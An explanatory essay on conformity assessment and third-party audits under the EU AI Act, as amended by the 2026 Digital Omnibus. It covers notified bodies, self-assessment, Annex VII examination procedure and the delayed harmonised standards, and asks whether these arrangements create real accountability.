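# Third-Party Audits under the EU AI Act: What They Can Verify and Whether They Create Accountability

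## What an audit is and how the EU AI Act is built

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. In July 2026 the EU amended it through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Act bans certain uses of AI, sets strict requirements for others, and has a separate chapter on models that can do many different tasks, such as the large language models behind chatbots.

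Under the EU AI Act, providers of AI systems for hiring, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure must assess those systems by an internal procedure with no notified body involved, according to the European Commission's summary of Article 43. A provider is the company or body that develops a system and markets it under its own name. A notified body is an independent organisation, usually private, that a member state has designated to assess such systems. The Digital Omnibus confirms that, among the sensitive uses the Act lists, only biometrics such as face recognition can bring in a notified body. The Act is therefore much narrower than commentators often suggest when they describe it as putting AI under mandatory independent audit. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025), for instance, states that notified bodies evaluate systems in all four of the areas above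 through external audits before deployment.

Large models are even further from a compulsory audit. The Act uses the term "conformity assessment" for showing that a product meets its requirements. Article 3 defines this as a process for "high-risk" AI systems, a legal category that does not include a language model on its own. The common belief that an audit is compulsory may come partly from an earlier stage of drafting. *Auditing large language models* (2023) reported at the time that the Commission was considering whether to class these models as high-risk, which would have meant "conformity assessments with the involvement of an independent third-party". The legislators instead gave the models their own chapter.

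### Who audits, and what they audit

An audit compares what a company or product does with a statement of what it should do. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) sorts audits by who conducts them. In a first-party audit, a company checks its own product. In a second-party audit, a customer checks a supplier or hires someone to do it. For example, a city government might test face-recognition software for bias before buying it. In a third-party audit, the examiner is independent of both sides and usually works to standards fixed in advance, as when the US Food and Drug Administration reviews a medical AI tool before it reaches the market.

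*Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) uses a stricter definition, under which an auditor who has a contract with the developer is a second party and only one without such a contract is a third party. In Europe, a provider normally chooses its own notified body and signs a contract with it, so most of what EU law calls third-party assessment would be second-party under this definition. EU law's looser definition is workable as long as readers keep the contract in mind. A third-party audit, then, is an examination against stated criteria by someone independent of both the developer and its customers, and who pays the examiner is evidence of how independent they are. Raji and colleagues similarly recommend looking at the actual arrangements of each scheme, because people use the labels inconsistently.

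Audits also differ in what they examine. Suppose one firm trains a large language model and another builds a tool on top of it that ranks job applicants. *Auditing large language models* distinguishes three kinds of audit. A governance audit examines the model developer as an organisation, checking how it obtained and filtered its training data, who is responsible for what, and whether its quality controls would catch a problem. A model audit tests the trained model before anyone has adapted it to a particular use, measuring, for example, how well it performs, how it copes with unexpected or hostile inputs, and how easily an attacker can extract private data from it. An application audit checks that the ranking tool's intended function is lawful and tracks the tool's effects over time.

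One type of audit cannot replace another. Careful data sourcing makes a model less likely to leak personal information, but *Auditing large language models* acknowledges that governance audits address discrimination and misinformation only indirectly. Continuous monitoring of an application, in turn, requires the developer to have set up a plan for it, and a governance audit is needed to establish that the plan exists. Readers therefore learn very little from a headline saying that an AI product "passed an audit" unless they know which type of audit it was.

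### Accountability, and five questions to put to an audit

An audit produces findings, but whether anyone has to answer for them is a separate question. The usual definition of accountability comes from Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration. His *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines it as "a relationship between an actor and a forum". The actor must account for what it did and give its reasons. The forum is a person or body entitled to question the actor and judge its answers, and that judgement can have consequences for the actor. Bovens had public officials and European institutions in mind, but the definition also fits companies fairly well. Here, the actor is the provider of an AI system or model, and the forum could be a regulator or a court.

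Scholars had disagreed about whether the last element, consequences, belongs in the definition, since some thought that reporting and debate were enough. Bovens holds that the possibility of a sanction separates being held to account from merely handing over information. The sanction need not be a fine, and the definition uses the milder word "consequences" because ombudsmen in many countries obtain redress without any formal power to punish. Transparency alone is not enough for accountability. A company that publishes a safety report for the general public has informed people, but no particular body has the job of questioning it.

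Bovens notes that many audit offices can expose waste and recommend improvements but cannot enforce them, so a parliament has to apply the pressure. An AI auditor may well be in the same position, in which case the audit creates accountability only if another body reads the report and has the power to act on it. Bovens also accepts self-imposed obligations, such as voluntary audits, so a company that chooses to be examined could count as accountable. But the obligation is weak if the company can drop it when the questions become unwelcome.

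Raji and colleagues approached the same problem from practice. They surveyed audit systems in finance, environmental protection, health care and other fields, and broke their design down into how a scheme selects its targets and scope, how independent the auditors are, what privileges they have, what professional standards bind them, and what must happen after the audit. Bovens's elements and these design features overlap heavily, and together they yield five questions to ask of any audit regime:

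1. Does anyone have to submit to examination? Without an obligation, the companies with most to hide can stay away.
2. Is the standard clear? An examiner can pass judgement only against some yardstick, and a word like "fairness" has several definitions that exclude one another, so somebody has to choose.
3. Is the examiner competent and independent? A judgement is worth little from someone who cannot understand the system, or who has reasons to go easy on it.
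4. Can the examiner see enough? Every audit system in the survey by Raji and colleagues gave auditors some route to confidential information, whereas outside examiners of AI have struggled to get it.
5. Do findings have consequences? Somebody must be able to make the company fix the fault, or make it pay for leaving the fault in place.

Good answers to most of these questions do not make up for a bad answer to one. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, a public body with plenty of technical expertise, regularly tested commercial face-recognition software. But as Raji and colleagues recount, it did not measure differences between demographic groups until 2019, so for years it missed that the software was up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. Companies can also exploit a narrow standard. The face-recognition company Clearview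 AI cited a civil-liberties organisation's test method to advertise perfect accuracy across demographic groups, while it faced legal action in several jurisdictions over how it had collected images of people's faces.

### The product-safety model

The drafters of the AI Act took its audit regime from the system that the EU already uses for toys, medical devices and many other goods, known since 2008 as the New Legislative Framework. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) describe how this system works in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*. They are staff of the German Accreditation Body, the public authority that checks the competence of private assessors in Germany.

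The legislature writes the requirements in general terms. For high-risk AI, these include managing risks, controlling data quality, keeping logs and providing for human oversight. European standards organisations then work out the technical detail. A provider that follows a harmonised standard cited in the EU's Official Journal is legally presumed to comply. The next step is the conformity assessment, for which the framework offers eight basic procedures, lettered A to H, that divide the work differently between the manufacturer and an outside body. Once the assessment is complete, the provider puts the CE marking on the product. National market surveillance authorities can check goods already on sale.

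Article 3 defines the CE marking as a marking by which a provider indicates that its AI system meets the legal requirements. A system can lawfully carry the marking even if no outsider has examined it, though shoppers tend to read it as a seal of approval from some authority.

The Commission borrowed all this partly to spare manufacturers a double assessment, since much AI sits inside products that the EU already regulates. A company that sells a medical scanner with AI in it can have the AI requirements checked within the procedure that the scanner must go through anyway. An AI component in a regulated product counts as high-risk only if the product's own law requires a third-party assessment. Jacobs and colleagues object that legislators wrote those product laws with the hazards of scanners and toys in mind, so the classification takes too little account of risks that come from the AI.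 According to the preamble to the Digital Omnibus, the AI Act complements product law by addressing bias, unpredictable behaviour and other dangers peculiar to AI. The Act's requirements do address those dangers, but that doesn't answer the objection, which is about which AI components have to meet the requirements.

General-purpose models raise a deeper difficulty because product law starts from a product's purpose, and these models have no single purpose. The Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation, and defines performance as the ability to achieve that purpose. This works well enough for software that ranks job applicants, since an examiner can check whether it ranks them accurately and without unlawful bias. A large language model may both draft contracts and debug software, so an examiner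 has no single performance to measure.

*Auditing large language models* explains how general models complicate auditing. Auditors of technology have traditionally examined systems with a specific function in a known setting, such as software that analyses X-ray images. They could ask whether the purpose was legitimate, or measure the effects on the people concerned. Neither approach is sufficient for a general model, because its developer knows little about how customers will eventually use it. Checking compliance with one sector's rules is not enough either, because the model may be used in every sector.

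The proposal argues for examining the model itself as well as the applications built on it, since some problems, such as flaws in the training data, are easiest to deal with at the source. It suggests that auditors either assess properties of the model that do not depend on use, or test it across many possible uses and combine the results. It calls this challenging but not impossible, which seems fair, though someone would have to judge how to weight the results, which no product standard for a single device has required.

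### High-risk systems and general-purpose models

The Commission's 2021 proposal classified AI only by risk. The Council and the European Parliament added the chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations. According to the European Parliament's research service in *AI Act* (2025), the Act now regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities.

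A model is part of a system, roughly as an engine is part of a car. Recital 97, one of the explanatory clauses in the Act's preamble, calls for the two to be kept distinct, and the European Commission explains in its published answers to questions about the Act that a model becomes a system only with further components, such as a user interface. The boundary is still partly unclear, because the Act defines "AI system" and "general-purpose AI model" but not "AI model". *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) points out that regulatory texts often define kinds of model without defining "model" itself, which causes trouble when a law gives different duties to those who make models and those who make systems. AI agents, programs that take actions as well as producing text, are systems that typically contain a general-purpose model, so both sets of rules can apply to the same product.

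An AI system is high-risk either because it is part of a regulated product (Annex I of the Act) or because it is used in one of eight sensitive areas (Annex III). The European Commission's examples include systems that assess whether someone can get a job, a loan or a particular medical treatment. Most AI systems are not high-risk. When the Commission prepared its proposal, it estimated that 85% of all AI systems would face no requirements under the Act.

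A general-purpose AI model, by contrast, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and others can build it into many different systems. The tool that ranks job applicants is a high-risk system, and once the high-risk rules take effect, its provider will have to assess it using the internal procedure. The language model inside the tool comes under the chapter on general-purpose models, which only the Commission supervises. The Act doesn't require a notified body to assess either the tool or the model.

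The Act places extra duties on providers of the most capable models, which it calls models "with systemic risk". Systemic risk means large-scale harm, for instance to public health, security or fundamental rights, that can spread from a powerful model through everything built on it. A model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because this is hard to establish directly, Article 51 presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are elementary calculations such as multiplications. A machine performing a billion billion of them every second would need nearly four months to reach the threshold.

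The Act uses computation as a stand-in for capability. According to Recital 111, computation is one of the relevant approximations, and people may understand the full range of a model's abilities better only after it is on the market. Computation is useful because a developer can add it up before release. The total includes the initial training and later steps meant to improve the model before deployment, such as fine-tuning and generating synthetic data.

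The threshold's weakness is that it stays fixed while the legal category depends on what the most advanced models can do. As training methods improve, a developer can get the same capabilities from less computation and stay below the threshold. The recital therefore provides for the threshold to change over time, and the Commission can change it, but the version of the Act consolidated on 27 July 2026 still has 10^25. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, based on criteria such as the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The provider can then ask for a reassessment. Classification by either route gives the provider more obligations and closer attention from the Commission, but does not require a conformity assessment. The provider can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show compliance.

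## Which AI must be examined by an outside body

Article 43 of the AI Act determines who assesses a high-risk system before it goes on sale. Biometric systems need a notified body unless the provider has fully applied the relevant technical standards. For the other sensitive uses in Annex III, such as hiring, credit and education, the provider does the assessment itself, which the Act calls internal control. AI in a regulated product follows the procedure in that product's own law. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that legislators rewrote the paragraph on regulated products but left the two paragraphs on Annex III unchanged.

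### Biometric systems

Annex III covers three biometric uses: identifying people remotely, sorting them by sensitive characteristics, and recognising their emotions. A provider may choose between internal control and a notified body if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications, which the Commission can issue when standards are late or inadequate. If neither exists, or the provider has followed them only in part, it must use a notified body.

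The duty will therefore cover fewer providers as standards appear. By October 2026 only one of the standards for high-risk AI had been published, according to the European Parliament's research service, so a biometrics company preparing now has to plan for an assessment by a notified body. Once the rest are available, it can follow them and assess itself. It will also decide whether it has followed them in full, and an authority would discover an overly generous judgement only if it checked later.

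Suppose a company sells face-recognition software to a private firm that runs a stadium. Whether the software counts as high-risk depends on where the cameras are. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give a nearly identical example. If cameras in the walls and ceilings film the crowd, and the software later compares the faces with a database to find offenders, it is remote biometric identification. The vendor then needs a notified body, unless it has fully applied the standards. If visitors have to step in front of a camera at the entrance, the identification is not "remote", because they take an active part in it. The vendor then needs no conformity assessment, even if the software is used to find banned fans.

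The guidelines base this distinction on the Act's preamble, which treats checks in which a person actively takes part as less intrusive. The distinction is weak in the stadium case, since a fan with a ticket has little choice about facing the camera. The guidelines are also only a draft from May 2026, and even a final version would not be binding. The European Commission acknowledges that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

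A provider can normally take its system to any notified body. But if the system is for the police, an immigration or asylum authority or an EU institution, the responsible market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. For EU institutions, this is the European Data Protection Supervisor. The exception doesn't make an outside examination mandatory, so a vendor that has fully applied the standards can still choose internal control for face-recognition software it sells to the police. The exception also covers only biometrics, so a vendor that sells the police a tool for predicting reoffending assesses its own product. Where the exception applies, a public body replaces a private assessor, but that authority may later have to investigate a system it approved.

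### Hiring, credit, education and the other listed uses

Points 2 to 8 of Annex III cover critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Article 43 prescribes internal control for all of them, whether or not the provider applies harmonised standards. A provider may also hire an outside auditor, but it must still carry out internal control.

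Under the draft guidelines, for example, a tool that compares CVs with a job description and produces scores or a "top 5" list is high-risk, even if recruiters can overrule it, because the ranking appreciably influences whom they consider. The vendor has to meet all the requirements for high-risk systems, but no outsider examines the tool before employers start using it.

Some vendors can avoid even internal control. Under Article 6(3), a provider may judge that its own Annex III system is not high-risk if the system does one of four things:

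- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- it prepares for an assessment that someone else will make.

According to the European Commission, software that organises the information in CVs into a searchable database and software that schedules interviews both qualify for the exemption from high-risk classification. Meeting one of the conditions is enough, so the provider does not have to show separately that the risk of harm is low, but the Commission wants authorities to read the conditions narrowly.

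A system that profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate things like their performance, reliability or behaviour, is always high-risk and cannot use the Article 6(3) exemption. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) notes that tools for recruitment, credit, migration and law enforcement usually profile people in some way, so most of them cannot use the exemption. A vendor also cannot avoid the rules by splitting a ranking tool into harmless-looking modules, because the Commission's draft guidelines treat modules that work together towards a high-risk purpose as one system.

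Nobody has to approve the provider's judgement in advance. The provider writes down its reasoning, enters the system in a public EU database and gives the assessment to authorities on request. The EU's Omnibus cut two items from the database entry to reduce costs. Market surveillance authorities can re-examine the classification, order the provider to comply, and fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules. The database helps them find systems to check, but it omits any product that a company has decided falls outside Annex III altogether, because the company would not register it.

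### AI inside regulated products

Most products in Annex I, including medical devices, toys and lifts, keep their existing procedure, with the AI requirements added to it. For example, EU medical-device law sorts devices into classes by risk, and software that analyses scans to help doctors diagnose cancer falls into a class that already needs an outside examiner, called a notified body. That body checks the software against both the medical rules and the AI Act, and also examines the provider's quality management system. Manufacturers can usually certify devices in the lowest class themselves, and the AI Act does not add an outside examiner there either, because AI in those devices is generally not high-risk under the product route.

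Toy manufacturers can sometimes avoid a notified body by applying harmonised standards that cover all the relevant safety requirements. Osborne Clarke reports that many companies had assumed AI in such products would not be high-risk, since the Act's definition depends on whether the product "is required to undergo" third-party assessment. The European Commission disagrees in its draft guidelines, arguing that compulsory standards are themselves a form of closer scrutiny, so the AI is high-risk whichever procedure the manufacturer picks. On this reading, a toy can contain high-risk AI and still be sold without a third-party assessment.

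The Omnibus confirms that this is lawful. Under the new Article 43(3), a manufacturer does not have to choose third-party assessment merely because a product's safety component contains high-risk AI. The 2024 text already allowed manufacturers to opt out of a notified body if they also applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements, and the Omnibus keeps that condition. As long as those standards are incomplete and the Commission has issued no common specifications, manufacturers cannot opt out, so a toymaker whose AI is a safety component needs a notified body. If a product also falls under Annex III, as a medical device that recognises emotions might, the product's assessment procedure takes precedence.

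The Omnibus reduced the number of products covered by Article 43. Disagreement over the Annex I products had delayed the political deal, which negotiators had expected in April 2026, according to the legal news site Mondaq. The final text moved machinery to a separate part of Annex I, where Article 43 does not apply. The Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. AI that serves only convenience or performance no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A product's need for outside assessment also does not make the AI inside it high-risk if the assessment is required only because of something like radio interference.

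### Chatbots and the Commission's own assessments

The model behind a chatbot needs no conformity assessment. The chatbot itself is a system, but an all-purpose assistant is not high-risk unless its provider intends it for one of the listed uses. A developer that markets its assistant for ranking job applicants must carry out internal control. If a customer turns a general assistant into a recruitment tool on its own initiative, the customer becomes the provider and takes over the assessment. The original developer must then supply documentation and technical access unless it has clearly stated that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one, which gives developers a reason to put such a statement in their terms.

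The amended Article 75 puts the Commission's AI Office in charge of AI in the largest online platforms and search engines, and of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with exceptions for regulated products and some public-sector and financial uses. The AI Office is also responsible for assessing these systems before they go on the market, but only if they are high-risk and Article 43 already requires a third-party assessment. These are mainly systems with biometric features. A chatbot company might need such an assessment if it adds a tool that recognises emotions from people's voices, but not if the tool recognises them from what people type, because the draft guidelines do not treat the content of text as biometric data.

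Even then, the Commission must entrust the testing to a notified body, which acts on the Commission's behalf, and the provider pays that body directly. But the provider applies to the Commission instead of picking its own examiner, and the Commission can withdraw the job from a notified body that does it badly.

### When the duties begin

None of these assessments is compulsory yet. The rules for Annex III systems apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in Annex I products from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. In the preamble to the Omnibus, the European Union attributes the delay to the late arrival of standards and guidance and to member states' slowness in setting up the responsible authorities. It argues that keeping the old dates would have raised companies' costs without justification. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera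 Lúcia Raposo (2026) calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says that they only give Brussels more time.

The later dates also enlarge the group of systems that may never face an assessment. A high-risk system that is on the market before its deadline is exempt from the rules until its provider significantly changes its design. The exemption applies to the type and model, so a vendor that has lawfully sold one copy of a CV-ranking tool by 1 December 2027 can keep selling the same version without any assessment, even a self-assessment. Providers of systems for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030. Few software products stay the same for long, so the number of systems that remain exempt will depend largely on which updates authorities regard as significant.

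### The dispute over self-assessment

When EU legislators set up the New Legislative Framework in 2008, they argued for self-assessment on the grounds that the manufacturer knows the design and production process in detail. This argument is reasonable for AI too, since the provider has the training data, the test results and the engineers who can explain them.

Self-assessment is also cheaper and faster. A provider must repeat the conformity assessment after every substantial modification, so a company that often updates its software would have to keep going back to a notified body. The European Union already describes the burden of compliance as heavier than expected, and Raposo calls the demands on high-risk systems excessive. She objects to the requirements themselves, whoever checks them, but compulsory outside assessment would add to the burden.

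The legislators gave a more modest reason in Recital 125 of the Act. Professional certifiers had experience with product safety, but systems such as hiring tools pose different kinds of risk, so they thought it right to limit outside assessment, at least in an initial phase. This is a good argument for waiting until auditors have learned the job, but not for keeping the limit permanently.

In a joint opinion on the 2021 proposal, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor argued that high-risk AI should generally undergo third-party assessment before it reaches the market, partly because nobody yet fully understood the risks.

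The EU's own product rules support them. The European Commission notes that pure internal control is meant for simple products that pose little risk to the public. Where more protection is necessary, some product laws allow internal control only if the manufacturer applies harmonised standards. Annex III systems are high-risk by definition, yet the provider of a hiring tool can assess its own compliance without following any standard. A toymaker can therefore face a stricter rule on self-assessment than a provider of hiring software.

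Defenders of self-assessment can reply that authorities still supervise it, since they can demand the documentation and impose fines. Osborne Clarke adds that customers will not buy a system if they disagree with how the provider has classified it. Pressure from customers probably helps when the buyer would suffer from a fault. It helps less with hiring software, because the buyer is the employer, while a biased ranking harms applicants, who may never learn that it existed. For uses like this, the case for an outside examiner is stronger than the Act's division of labour suggests.

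The Commission can change that division without a new law. Under Article 43(6), it can extend assessment by notified bodies, in whole or in part, to any of the uses in points 2 to 8, unless Parliament or the Council objects. It must consider how well internal control has prevented harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. How well internal control works will be hard to judge because no outsider routinely sees the results. Capacity may take a long time to develop if the Commission does not extend the duty first. Notified bodies have little reason to recruit experts in hiring software while no provider has to buy an assessment from them, and the Omnibus's list of fields in which they can seek designation includes no Annex III use except biometrics.

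## How a notified body examines a high-risk system

Annex VII of the AI Act sets out how a notified body examines a system. Suppose a vendor sells a stadium operator software that uses face recognition to pick banned fans out of the filmed crowd, and the vendor has not fully applied the technical standards. A notified body must then examine the vendor's quality management system, meaning its documented procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its AI, and the technical documentation for this particular product. After approving both, the body keeps checking on the vendor.

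Jacobs and colleagues give a good reason for examining the company as well as the product. Some AI systems keep learning after they are sold, and others work in ways that nobody can fully trace, so a single inspection of the product is inconclusive. Much therefore depends on how the company responds when its system does something unexpected.

### The application, the paperwork and the data

The vendor files two applications. One, for the quality management system, contains the written procedures, an explanation of how the vendor will keep them effective, a list of every AI system they cover, and the technical documentation for each. The other, for the stadium software, contains that product's technical documentation again. In both, the vendor declares that it has not lodged the same application with any other notified body. Notified bodies must also tell one another which approvals and certificates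 they have refused. The vendor can choose its notified body, but these rules make it hard to try several until one approves.

The body first decides whether the vendor's quality management system satisfies Article 17 of the Act, and sends the vendor its conclusions and reasons. It might look at who must approve a new software version, or how the vendor collects customers' reports of wrongful matches. The evidence at this stage is the vendor's own description of its practices, so an examiner can spot a missing procedure but will find it much harder to tell whether staff follow the existing ones.

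The technical documentation describes the system, its data, its tests and its risks. If it gives a false alarm rate of one in 10,000 innocent visitors, the notified body can check the arithmetic and ask whether the test images looked like a floodlit crowd or like passport photographs, but it does this without having seen the software run.

Point 4.3 of Annex VII requires the vendor to give the notified body full access to the data used to train, tune and test the model, where this is relevant and only as far as the body's task requires. The access can be remote, with security safeguards. The body can therefore count how many of the faces in the training data belong to older people or to dark-skinned women, instead of taking the vendor's word for it. But the vendor still chose the data, and a well-balanced collection of faces does not prove that the software works equally well on all of them.

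### Extra tests, and when the body may open the model

If the file leaves doubts, the body can require the vendor to supply more evidence or run further tests. Under point 4.4, a body that is not satisfied with the vendor's tests must carry out adequate tests itself, "as appropriate". For the stadium software, it could collect its own set of faces, run them through the system and count the false alarms. It would need a working copy of the system or a remote connection to it, but would not have to look inside the model.

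Point 4.5 deals with looking inside. The vendor must open the model, including its relevant parameters, which are the numbers the model has learned in training, only under these conditions:

- the access is necessary to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements;
- the body has exhausted all other reasonable means of checking, and they have proved insufficient;
- the body makes a request and gives reasons for it;
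- the access respects EU law on intellectual property and trade secrets.

Annex VII does not name anyone to settle a disagreement about whether other means of verification have been exhausted. The notified body has some leverage because it may certify only a system that complies, so a vendor that withholds the model risks being refused a certificate. For face recognition, access to the model's internals will seldom be the main issue, since an examiner can measure false alarms without it.

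The larger weakness is in point 4.4. The body has to run its own tests only if the vendor's tests don't satisfy it, so a certificate can lawfully rest entirely on the vendor's measurements. Accepting them also spares the body a lot of testing. To be 95% confident that the true false-alarm rate is no higher than one in 10,000, it would have to run about 30,000 faces of people who are not in the database and see no false alarms. It would need about as many more for each group whose error rate it wanted to confirm separately. Examiners will be tempted to check only whether the vendor's tests are plausible, and Annex VII allows this if they find the tests convincing.

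Under the 2024 Act, the notified body for a regulated product containing AI, such as a medical scanner, could demand data, tests and model access, but it examined the quality management system only if the product's own law required that. The Commission's proposal for the Digital Omnibus would have added the quality management system and deleted the points on data, tests and access. Jacobs and colleagues warned that, because some product laws rely on quality assurance alone, a notified body could then have approved high-risk AI without testing or inspecting the system. The adopted text, as shown in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, requires the body to examine the quality management system and keeps the points on data, tests and access. It also extends the later audits to these products.

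### The certificate

If the stadium software complies, the body issues a certificate that identifies the vendor and the system and gives the body's conclusions and any conditions. The certificate can last up to four years for Annex III systems such as this one, and up to five years for AI in regulated products. The body can extend it, up to the same limit, after reassessing the system.

The vendor then signs a declaration of conformity, which makes it responsible for compliance, and adds the CE marking. The notified body's identification number must follow the marking. Software that the vendor assessed alone carries the marking without a number, so buyers can tell whether an outsider examined it.

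The vendor also uploads a scan of the certificate to the EU database of high-risk systems. The Act requires the certificate "and its annexes" to contain the information needed to evaluate the system's compliance, but the vendor has to upload only the certificate. For biometric systems used in policing, migration and border control, the entry is in a section closed to the public and doesn't include the certificate.

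A notified body that finds a system non-compliant must refuse the certificate and give detailed reasons. If the fault lies in the training data, the refusal must explain what was wrong with the data, and the vendor must retrain the model before applying again. For example, a vendor whose software confuses dark-skinned faces because it was trained on too few of them would have to retrain it, not just adjust a setting and resubmit. Vendors can appeal a refusal because the Act requires an appeal procedure against notified bodies' decisions.

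The Act also allows some systems to be used before their assessment is complete. For exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life, a market surveillance authority can authorise a system for a limited period while the procedure continues, if it concludes that the system meets the requirements. If there is a specific and imminent threat to life, the police can start using a system without authorisation and request it during or after use. If the authority refuses, the police must stop using the system immediately and discard all the results.

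### When the system changes faster than its certificate

Software companies rarely go four years without changing a product. A vendor that releases an update every month will have released 48 by the time its first four-year certificate expires.

A system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The stadium vendor would alter the purpose if it started offering its software to shops for recognising customers' emotions. Replacing the underlying model would very probably affect compliance.

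Under Annex VII, smaller changes may not need a new assessment. The vendor must tell the notified body about any change that could affect the system's compliance or intended purpose. The body then decides whether the change requires a new assessment or only a supplement to the existing certificate. The supplement is valid only as long as the certificate is.

When a system continues to learn after the sale, changes that the vendor described in the technical documentation at the outset do not count as substantial modifications. The stadium software might adapt to each venue's lighting, for example, within limits that the body has already seen. This is a sensible way to certify a system that keeps changing, but it depends on how tightly the vendor sets those limits and whether the body insists on tight ones.

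All of these rules work only if somebody notices the change and recognises its importance. The vendor is the first to judge which updates could affect compliance. Correcting a spelling mistake in a menu plainly could not, but a new method for sharpening blurred images is harder to classify, because it could improve accuracy overall while reducing it for one group of people. If the vendor considers the update harmless and says nothing, the notified body will learn of it only at an audit.

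A system can also get worse without any change by its vendor. The stadium might install cheaper cameras, or fans might start wearing masks. Jacobs and colleagues point to skewed feedback loops, which can make a system increasingly biased. For example, if guards stop members of one ethnic group more readily and the software learns from the matches they confirm, it will report more and more matches in that group.

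Continuous surveillance is therefore essential in their view, and Annex VII provides for some. The vendor must let the body into the places where it designs, develops and tests its systems. The body must periodically audit the vendor to check that it follows its own procedures, including its plan for monitoring the product after sale, and must give the vendor a report. The body may, but need not, retest certified systems during these audits.

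Annex VII doesn't set an interval for the audits or mention unannounced visits. A notified body could keep up with most software by visiting every few months and rerunning its tests each time, but it could also satisfy the annex with rare visits spent reading meeting minutes, which would not be enough to keep up. Even so, the procedure is much stronger than internal control under Annex VI. Under internal control, the provider of a hiring tool, for example, verifies its own quality management system, reads its own technical documentation, and checks that its development process and monitoring match that documentation, and no outsider later checks whether it still does any of this.

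### What the body measures the system against

The requirements, in Articles 9 to 15 of the Act, cover risk management, data, documentation, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. None of them sets a maximum error rate. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the notified body has to decide whether the stadium software reaches it.

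Suppose the stadium holds 40,000 people. A false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 means that guards will wrongly stop about four people at a full match, and a rate of one in 1,000 means about 40. The vendor can change the rate because face-recognition software scores how alike two faces are, and somebody has to choose the threshold score that triggers an alarm. With a higher threshold, the guards stop fewer innocent fans but miss more of the banned ones, and the examiner cannot determine by testing which balance is appropriate.

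Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the detail. CEN and CENELEC, two private European organisations whose members are the national standards bodies, are responsible for writing them. In 2021 CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21.

The European Parliament's research service reports that the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025, but CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline. The Commission updated the request in June 2025 and extended the deadline to August, which they also missed.

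CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) reports that CEN and CENELEC's technical boards agreed on exceptional measures in October 2025. They asked for a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, and aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. The European Trade Union Confederation, which attended the committee's meeting in Copenhagen that November, reports in CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* that the drafts were at different stages and that the Commission was pressing for delivery.

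CEN and CENELEC approved the first standard under the Act, EN 18286 on quality management systems, in June 2026, according to their *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. They had published it by the end of July, when they announced it in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). It had no special legal force at that point, because a standard creates a presumption of compliance only after the European Commission has reviewed it against the Act and it has been cited in the Official Journal. EN 18286 was cited there on 14 October 2026, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. A week later, the European Parliament's research service still described all the other standards as under development.

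EN 18286 arrived first, and it gives notified bodies a standard for assessing the vendor's procedures, which is half of their task under Annex VII. For the other half, they have no cited standard on how accurate face recognition should be or how to test it, so they would have to interpret Article 15 themselves. Two competent bodies could examine the same software and disagree about whether four false alarms at a match are too many.

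Companies can't fill the gap with an existing international standard either, at least not for quality management. Many in the industry had looked to ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation. The European Commission found it unsuitable, according to its February 2026 reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The standard differs fundamentally from the Act in its definition of "risk" and in the purpose of a management system. A company certified under ISO/IEC 42001 therefore cannot rely on that certificate to satisfy Article 17.

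The Commission could fill the gap with common specifications, but in February 2026 it was not planning to. It said it might issue guidance in the meantime and would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate.

### Whether standards bodies should decide questions of rights

The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius objected to this arrangement in 2021, when the Act was still a draft, because it would leave standards bodies to settle questions of fundamental rights. The stadium example illustrates their concern. Four wrongful stops at a match may be tolerable if they fall on the crowd at random, but they are harder to defend if nearly all of them fall on fans from one ethnic minority. Somebody has to decide how much inequality the Act permits, and a committee of technical experts seems poorly suited to that decision.

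Defenders of the arrangement reply that a law cannot set technical thresholds. The European Commission points out that EU product legislation has left such details to standards since 1985. It argues that turning legal requirements into specifications takes technical expertise and knowledge of the industry, and that companies are the main users of those specifications. They have a point, since a false-alarm rate that suits a stadium might be useless at a border crossing, and legislators would struggle to revise hundreds of such figures as the technology improved. The Act's 10^25 threshold for general-purpose models has the same weakness.

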